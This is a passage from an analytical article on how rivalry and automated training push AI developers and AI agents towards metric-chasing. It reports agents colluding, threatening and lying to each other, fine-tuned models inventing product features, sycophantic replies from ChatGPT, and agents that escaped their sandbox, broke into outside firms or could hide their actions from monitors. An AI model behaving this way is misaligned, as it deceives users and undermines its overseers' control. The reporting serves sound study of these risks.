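"AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency" (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, reports something similar in simulated financial markets. Programs with private information about an asset learned to trade on it less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high. The fast trading firms in London, by contrast, kept racing each other. In some of the simulated markets, the programs maintained their restraint by retaliating when price movements suggested that another program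 was trading aggressively. In others, they all became cautious because they shared a flaw in how they learned. A program that traded aggressively and lost money through bad luck tended to give up the approach for good.

Later research has found limits to these results. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) let Q-learning sellers choose advertising bids as well as prices, and found that consumers were better off under some conditions. The sellers could learn to bid less against one another for advertising space, which lowered their costs and so their prices. Collusion can thus help consumers when it ends wasteful competition, as Ichihashi and Kim's cap on addictive features would.

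Researchers have also moved on from Q-learning to large language models (LLMs). *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues in which LLM sellers kept prices 30 to 40 per cent above competitive levels. In the paper's own simulated auctions, sellers asked for higher prices when a user put them under urgent pressure, even with an overseer present. That pressure is closer to the sales quotas at Wells Fargo than to rivalry. Collusion may be less stable in real markets, where AI agents would usually differ from one another. A 2026 working paper by Keppo and colleagues found that such differences weaken collusion, according to *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026).

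Li and colleagues studied emails between LLM agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in 20 simulations, each covering a year. About 13 per cent of the 2,583 emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. Roughly a fifth of these were attempts at collusion. In one, an agent suggested that a competitor join it in charging $3.00 for water, because low prices were reducing everyone's profits. The agents' instructions didn't mention collusion. Firms can think of colluding without software, but automating how they compete can also change how strongly they compete, so rivalry isn't entirely a fixed condition.

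### What "Moloch's Bargain" found

Petrol stations sell a standard product and compete mainly on price. Sellers who can also compete through their claims about a product can mislead people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained LLMs to win over an audience and measured whether they became less truthful. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about contests in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up with the others.

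El and Zou used two small models with publicly available weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by another LLM, each commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred.

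The researchers trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience had preferred, along with the reasoning that had produced it. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict each person's comments on both messages, so that it might learn why one had won. Another LLM then checked new messages for misleading content. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention what the case was made of. After text feedback, the model's pitch included "soft and flexible silicone material", which was not in the product description.

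The paper's headline result is that a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. El and Zou repeated these figures in the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The table gives the underlying results. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training had not made a model more popular.

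| Task | Model | Training | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
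| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The "6.3 per cent increase in sales" means that Llama beat an even split by 6.3 percentage points after rejection fine-tuning. The 14.0 per cent rise in deception comes from the other training method and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The election figures, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, combine Llama's gain with Qwen's disinformation. Both social media figures come from a single model and method, and the effect is much larger, at about 31 more misleading posts per thousand.

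Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, but success did not always rise with it. Rejection fine-tuning increased the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading by more than half, yet the pitches were hardly more popular. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Before training, Llama's rate of disinformation was nearly five times Qwen's, and afterwards both were between about 4 and 7 per cent. Training may have moved each model towards the amount of made-up content that this audience rewarded, though two models are too few to be sure.

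The small base rates also make the percentages unreliable. A reader of *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objected to their "spurious precision". El and Zou validated the automatic checker by labelling 20 messages for each type of harm by hand. This is too few to tell whether the checker wrongly flags one honest message in a hundred, which would matter because it flags only about two in a hundred altogether. The audience was also simulated, so its members could not discover that a watch case was not silicone, whereas a real customer could return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might punish invented claims.

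### A competition without a rival

El and Zou conclude that market competition can erode the safe behaviour of AI models. However, the two messages in each training comparison came from the same model. Rejection fine-tuning raises the probability of the winning message given the product description and does not use the losing message. The training involves no competitor's pitch, no revenue lost to a competitor and no competitor that improves in response. A shop with no competitors could use the same procedure to choose between two versions of its own advertisement.

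The experiment therefore shows what happens when automated training raises an approval metric and very little else counts. The models were instructed to be truthful, which makes the result more worrying, but the training rewarded only the audience's choice. In terms of the earlier numerical example, the weight on the metric was close to 1 from the start. The result fits a monopolist running A/B tests as well as it fits competing sellers.

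Separating the two explanations would take at least three versions of the experiment, with the same models, products and amount of training:

- In a solo version, each simulated customer would see one pitch and decide whether to buy. The model would learn from whichever of its pitches sold best.
- A pairwise version would repeat El and Zou's procedure, to show whether direct comparison matters in itself. A customer who must choose between two pitches may favour the one with more specific claims, true or not.
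- In a rivalry version, two separately trained sellers would compete for the same customers over many rounds, each learning from its sales against the other's latest pitches.

If the solo seller became as deceptive as the rivals, training for approval would be the cause. If the rivals became more deceptive than the solo seller, and kept becoming more so as they adapted to each other, rivalry would have added to the deception. Researchers would need to compare the versions at similar levels of persuasiveness, because one version could look more harmful only because it trained the models more effectively. To test automation as well, they could ask human copywriters to write for the same audiences, with and without a rival, and pay them based on sales.

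### Experiments that change the amount of competition

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied rivalry while keeping automation fixed. The study simulated markets using the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, had LLM merchants write the product listings, and varied the share of products that several merchants sold in direct competition. It reports that merchants invented very few product features when their products were distinctive, but many more when others sold the same things. This is what the rivalry explanation predicts, although the paper doesn't give figures for each level of competition.

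The merchants followed written prompts and received no training on sales, so the study complements El and Zou's but doesn't supply the missing control. Even the basic prompt included an instruction to win sales "against direct competitors". A stronger one included a warning that leaving out any feature a top competitor listed would lose the sale, and an instruction to ignore "generic disclaimers". Merchants may have invented features partly because the prompt came close to instructing them to do so. In crowded markets they also saw more similar listings, which left them fewer honest ways to stand out.

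Lying could be reduced even under competition. Yang and colleagues added a reputation penalty, based on customers' complaints, that reduced a merchant's later sales. The penalty had little effect by itself. When a merchant's rating fell, the researchers also told it in a note that one of its changes was hurting its sales and should be reversed. When the note stayed in place after ratings recovered, the share of added features that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A neutral note sent at the same moments made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues call the new behaviour self-interested honesty, but the note included an instruction, so the merchants may partly have been obeying it.

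Other simulations suggest that rivalry is only one of several pressures that lead AI sellers to deceive. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put sellers under pressure from a price war, higher platform fees or debt. In markets where buyers could rely only on sellers' reputations, deception was about the same under all three. In markets that added a safeguard called a warrant, deception fell almost to zero under pressure from fees or debt, but in a price war it stayed close to its level without the safeguard. Rivalry may therefore matter most because it weakens a safeguard that works under other pressures.

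Sellers can also deceive often from the start. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), LLM agents bidding for work had deception rates above 84 per cent before they had learned from experience. The rates for El and Zou's untrained models in sales and social media were between about 1 and 8 per cent. The two papers define deception differently, but such a wide gap suggests that the task and the prompt can matter more than training.

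Li and colleagues ran 12 of their models both alone and among competitors, which is the right comparison for isolating rivalry. The models earned an average of $3,076 alone and $1,447 among competitors. But they compared only business results, such as profit and survival. They measured deception only in emails between competitors, and an agent working alone has no competitors to email. Agents with falling revenue were not detectably more likely to send misleading or collusive emails. Agents were more likely to send them when they were low on stock or had recently received one from the same competitor.

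## Have AI developers chased metrics because of rivals or because of automated training?

El and Zou trained models on the approval of simulated people. In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model it had trained partly on the approval of real users. It withdrew the model within days. OpenAI published an account of the mistake and journalists later interviewed its staff, so outsiders know an unusual amount about who decided what.

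### How users' ratings entered the training

ChatGPT users can rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company used these ratings. After a model has learned from examples of good replies, OpenAI gives it a prompt, scores its replies with several reward signals, and adjusts it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure things like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and people at OpenAI decide how much each signal counts. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, they added a signal based on users' ratings.

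An example with made-up scores shows what an extra signal can do. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model produces two replies.

| Reply | Score on the other signals | Score on user ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Praises the plan | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Training makes the flattering reply more likely, rather than the honest one, only if ratings count for more than 37.5 per cent of the total, and this can happen without anyone asking for flattery. OpenAI did not give its actual weights, but it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

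### The testers who thought it felt off

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful, which OpenAI then tried on some of its users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

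A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". Team members thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and gave too much praise, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. According to OpenAI, the warning was milder: some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no formal pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

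Managers then had to choose between good figures and unmeasured doubts, and they chose the figures. OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. On Sunday, the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Facebook's managers would have made a similar mistake if they had waited only a month, instead of two years, to judge the feed with fewer quality rules.

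This is poor evidence for the simplest lost-moderation view, because OpenAI had kept people involved in the decision. Testers noticed the problem before the launch, and managers overruled them. Automation still mattered, since nobody could have reviewed every reply during training, and an employee writing flattering replies by hand could at least have objected. Software also gave the managers precise measurements of what users liked, while the testers could offer only an impression.

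The managers may have believed that HH was better for users, like the well-meaning host in Kleinberg and colleagues' account. They then restored a version from March. That decision is harder to excuse as a failure to notice the problem, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly included that version among those he found too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

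### Was OpenAI responding to rivals?

OpenAI did not mention competitors in its account of the April launch. The omission proves little, since a company would rather admit to a testing failure than to cutting corners to beat rivals. OpenAI's interest in repeat use began long before that launch. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues could not see why it mattered whether people used the product at all.

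At that time, OpenAI's rivals were trying to catch up with it. Goldman (2025) recalls that Google had declared a "code red" because ChatGPT might threaten its search business. Since OpenAI was ahead when it began counting users, commercial incentives explain the decision better than fear of a rival does. OpenAI needed customers to keep subscribing and investors to keep paying for expensive staff and computers. Rivalry may have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI could have spent less without competitors.

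OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people returning to its chatbot shows that it is useful. With a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. But on average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because lonely or distressed people used it more. Either way, frequent use was a doubtful measure of how much the product helped people.

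The evidence that rivalry drove the pursuit of metrics is stronger for autumn 2025. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the message described it to the Times.

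Here a manager cited competition while setting a growth target, and he treated the reception of a safer product as a problem. The rivalry explanation predicts this when a competitor gains ground, and it did not require a new training method. However, users would probably have complained about GPT-5 even without a good alternative, and a company can also attract daily users by giving better answers. OpenAI also did not bring HH back. It said an October update had made the model better at recognising people in distress. That month, Altman announced that customers could choose a friendlier personality and that adults could soon have erotic conversations.

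### The code red

On 1 December 2025, Altman raised the alarm to "code red". Goldman links this to the success of Google's new model, Gemini 3. Gemini's monthly users had already grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. ChatGPT was still well ahead, with 800 million users a week.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes him as putting mass popularity ahead of long-range projects such as artificial general intelligence. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave a blander account a week later, telling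 a conference that the code red was largely about improving the models faster in chosen areas (Fortune, 2025).

These delays suggest a change in priorities. A rival's progress led OpenAI to put ChatGPT's popularity ahead of several things it had wanted to build. That does not necessarily mean it gave users' interests less weight. Quartz reports that the improvements Altman asked for included more speed, better reliability and answers to a wider range of questions, all of which most users would welcome.

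More worryingly, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, relying on a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals" instead of having human professionals vet the chatbot's output. If that is right, competition led OpenAI to rely less on human judgement and more on the kind of feedback that had helped to spoil GPT-4o eight months earlier. That would match the chain Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which rivalry removes the moderators. But this is a second-hand account of an unpublished memo, and better use of feedback might mean learning which replies people still value a month later.

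Postponing advertising also delayed a change in OpenAI's incentives. An extra hour of conversation with a subscriber uses computing power and brings in no extra fee, whereas an hour with advertisements can earn money. Subscriptions still gave OpenAI a reason to care about use, because it was struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

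OpenAI also missed a target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. By April 2026, it had fallen short of several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. Altman later told TIME that in product direction and research "we fell behind where we wanted to be", and eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that the company began winding down side projects, including its video app Sora. Competition from Anthropic drew OpenAI away from consumer entertainment and towards software that businesses pay for because it completes their work. Businesses can still misjudge that work, but they have little reason to want their staff to spend longer with a chatbot. Competing with Google for consumers and with Anthropic for businesses may therefore push OpenAI towards different metrics.

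### Twenty-seven tries at a public ranking

AI developers also compete for places on public rankings. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry statistical model to turn the votes into scores that take account of each opponent's strength. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 per cent of their contests, and one 11 points ahead should win about 52 per cent.

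First place on a leaderboard is worth having only because competitors want it too, and a developer can take it only from another. A Google model reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model regained the lead a day later. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developing a model takes too long for the lead to change this quickly unless companies are testing several versions at once.

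"The Leaderboard Illusion" found evidence that AI developers privately tested multiple versions of their models on Arena, using head-to-head comparisons collected between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main ranking shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. A developer could learn each version's score in private and release the best one, and Arena did not have to publish the other scores. The paper acknowledges that many of its researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models on Arena.

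Testing many versions can raise the published score through luck or because voters prefer some versions. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a margin of error of about ±21 points, or a standard deviation of about 11. The highest of the 27 scores would average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the published score would be about 21 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 21 points, so identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them, but their margins of error also overlapped.

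The researchers' estimates of the gain from testing more versions are less reliable. They say in one place that testing ten versions in a simulation raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test several versions, and that helping developers find their best model was good.

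Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but they do not remove the effect of tailoring a model to the voters, because the model will keep pleasing them. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a model customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

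An experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests how far tailoring can go. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the ranking, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the ranking itself. Even so, the model got much better at one kind of test while improving little on other tasks.

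The Arena case supports the rivalry explanation more clearly than the GPT-4o launch does. Members of the public cast the votes, and people at the companies decided how many versions to submit. Automation may have made the versions easier to produce, but it did not create the contest for first place.

### What Arena has changed

Arena's April 2026 rules still let developers test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public limit, perhaps three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Willison had complained that unpublished scores give companies a strong incentive to game the ranking, and that incentive remains.

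Other rules are stricter. If Arena collected votes before a model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants its model listed before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Under LMArena's rules in September 2025, public models with higher scores appeared in more contests. Arena now usually gives all public models the same chance of appearing, with exceptions for new and leading ones.

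Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those using its evaluations, and attributed rising demand to "intense competition between AI labs". Its annualised revenue from paid evaluations grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Developers are paying to learn what voters like, which could help them improve their products or flatter voters more efficiently.

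The voting is also becoming automated. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that in July 2026 it introduced rankings based on reward models, software trained on millions of votes to predict which reply people would prefer. If developers can use such scores while building a model, they could compare far more versions than human voters have time to judge. Whether users benefited would again depend on how much weight the developer gave the score. In October 2026, Arena added an index of unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have completed a task. This gives developers another measure to compete on, though they could learn to game it too.

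### When the developers automate themselves

AI developers are also automating their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic based the figures on ratings by its own models, which might overstate Claude's part in the work. If they did so equally in both months, the increase could be real even though the 26 per cent figure was too high.

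The figure cannot show which effect of automation is growing. If Claude runs more experiments and builds more versions while people choose the targets, automation mainly makes the search more powerful. If Claude also sets the reward signals or decides whether a new model is ready for release, it may replace the people who would have objected. At OpenAI, the warning came from staff who tried the product and disliked how it behaved. An automated reviewer might have given the same warning, but one trained on users' ratings might have rated HH as highly as the users did.

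Competition intensified over the same months. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, which had led the industry when ChatGPT appeared. If either company pursued its metrics harder that autumn than in the spring, comparing the two periods would not show how much of the change came from stronger rivals and how much from more automated research. Each can also increase the other, because a company that is losing customers has more reason to automate its research, and faster research gives its competitors less time to respond. Every leading AI developer with automated research also has serious competitors, so AI has no comparison case like the German petrol station that adopted pricing software with no other station in its postcode.

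## What would restrain metric pursuit among racing AI developers?

If organisations pursued metrics harder because they lost human moderation, keeping people in AI developers' decision chains should help even during a race. If rivalry was the cause, managers will overrule those people, so a remedy would have to bind several companies at once, through an agreement or a common rule, or reduce the value of being first.

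If the causes multiply each other's effects, easing either one helps, though not equally. In the earlier numerical example, an organisation that searches widely and puts a heavy weight on its metric gains far more value by balancing its weights than by searching less. If its weights are already balanced, searching less only does harm. Slowing AI research therefore makes most sense if developers are giving too much weight to speed or popularity, and otherwise mostly delays the benefits.

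### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013 report, 2016 journal article) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call e "enmity", but it can equally stand for how much a company loses by not being first.

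Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's victory, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and it loses ε/n from the extra risk in those cases. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety.

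When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. That stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, so a larger lead lets the leader be safer.

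The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1, so dropping all precautions is worth as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

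More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. So does more knowledge, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. More teams can reduce the risk, but only when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because a weak team that cuts corners rarely beats four others.

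Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and favouring lines of research where cutting corners brings little advantage. Reducing the reward for being first, as batch auctions do in trading, would also lower e.

The paper does not consider a team that takes full precautions whatever the others do. A further calculation, made for this reference, suggests that a pledge to do so can greatly reduce the risk in a small race. With two teams, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team normally chooses s = 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. If one team binds itself to s = 1 and the other knows it, the other's best choice rises to about 0.82, because it is under less pressure, and the risk falls to about 12 per cent. The careful team's chance of winning safely also rises, from 25 to 33 per cent. But once its rival has become more careful, it could gain by breaking its pledge,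 so the pledge has to be binding. With five teams, one team's pledge reduces the risk only from 80 to about 75 per cent, because the other four still race one another.

The model leaves out customers and regulators. It also treats each team as a single decision-maker, so it can't show whether reviewers inside a team would help. Automated research could lower the risk by letting the leader pull far ahead, which makes capability matter more, or raise it by letting everyone catch up quickly, which leaves the leader less room to be careful.

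### When a company can afford to trust its rivals

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the race as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all took care but each expects to gain by rushing. They say cooperation is more likely when companies trust one another and see large benefits in everyone taking care ("shared upside") and large losses in everyone rushing ("shared downside"). It is also more likely when a company would lose little by taking care while others rush ("low exposure") and gain little by rushing while others take care ("low advantage").

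Some made-up payoffs show why trust isn't enough by itself.

| What the companies do | Payoff to the first company in a fierce race | Payoff with lower exposure and advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 3 | 3 |
| First takes care, second rushes | 0 | 0.5 |
| First rushes, second takes care | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both rush | 1 | 1 |

In the fierce race, the first company does better by rushing whatever the second does, so it would rush even if it fully trusted the second to take care. In the last column, it does better by taking care if it thinks the second is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Customers who prefer careful suppliers, or regulators who punish rushed releases, could change the payoffs in this way.

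Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that developers can safely ignore safety risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. This wouldn't help where a company correctly thinks it would lose most of its customers by waiting, because that company needs a different incentive.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is less hopeful about changing individual companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he argues that some processes, such as wars and economies, depend very little on who carries out each part. In one story, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need suppliers or customers outside their network. The companies use up what people need to live, though no person or machine set out to harm anyone.

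One objection to Critch's argument is that a company whose AI really did what its shareholders wanted could compete just as hard without killing them. Critch needs to explain why such a company would eventually act against their interests. Competition could be the reason if protecting people cost so much that careful companies failed. If protection costs little, a careful company can survive, and it does matter who runs it. Critch's argument therefore implies that a company founded to be more careful will end up behaving like its competitors when care is expensive.

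### A pledge that depended on the competition

Anthropic is a good test of that prediction because its founders left OpenAI to start a more safety-focused company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which developers would compete on safety.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to the case in Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone knows everyone's capability, since the leader's caution depends on its lead. It is also unusually direct evidence for rivalry, because Anthropic made its restraint depend on where its competitors stood.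 Anthropic had chosen to make the original pledge, which is a reason to doubt that it was citing competitors to excuse something it wanted to do for the money anyway.

By June, Anthropic's research institute had said in an essay that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The institute argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a chance to decide what to do. The calculation for five teams supports this argument, though the one for two teams suggests that a binding pledge could do more.

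In September, Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly, and warned that commercial incentives could produce "a race to the bottom". His plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step puts more people in a position to object, while the other two reduce rivalry, so Amodei evidently thought human oversight would not be enough by itself.

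Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the first step, and the heads of SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gains the most from freezing everyone's position. Companies further behind also have a reason to like a slowdown, since it could give them time to catch up. Neither motive shows that the safety concern is false, but a public endorsement is weak evidence of restraint until a company gives something up.

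### Pauses that OpenAI took alone

Altman said an incident in July 2026 forced OpenAI to pause training. AI agents the company was testing escaped their test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, which makes the incident an extreme case of metric pursuit.

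In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: the break-in, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of cyber capability that the company's safety rules call "Critical". Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources into safety work while some training was on hold.

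In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models and had teams of agents look for other ways out. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

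Competitors did not wait during those 11 days. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, Reuters and 9to5Google reported. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI paused training and held back the model without an agreement and while its rivals carried on, so its managers had some freedom to choose despite the rivalry. It is harder to say how much, because the pauses lasted days or weeks and OpenAI still had a strong product to sell in Astra, which it had begun releasing in early September. It also had selfish reasons to stop, since agents that attack other companies expose their owner to lawsuits and investigations. By late October, OpenAI had told more than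 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The pauses also suggest that for human moderation to work, people in the decision chain need evidence as well as authority. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers overruled testers who had only a feeling that something was wrong with a version of ChatGPT. In 2026, they had records of a break-in and outside victims, and the decision to stop came from the top of the company. Automated systems can easily act faster than people can collect such evidence.

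### Who pays the examiner?

Outside evaluators could supply some of that evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

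Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would check that a company kept its commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models were safe. The company's managers would still decide whether to release a model. An evaluator who reported to the public would be harder to ignore than an employee, though managers under enough pressure could release the model anyway.

The independence of evaluators matters too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also objects that METR has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. These links don't show that anyone's judgement is biased, but an evaluator that a developer can choose and replace could face the same pressure as a garage or a rating agency that fears losing customers. A regulator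 could avoid much of this pressure by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on every developer.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

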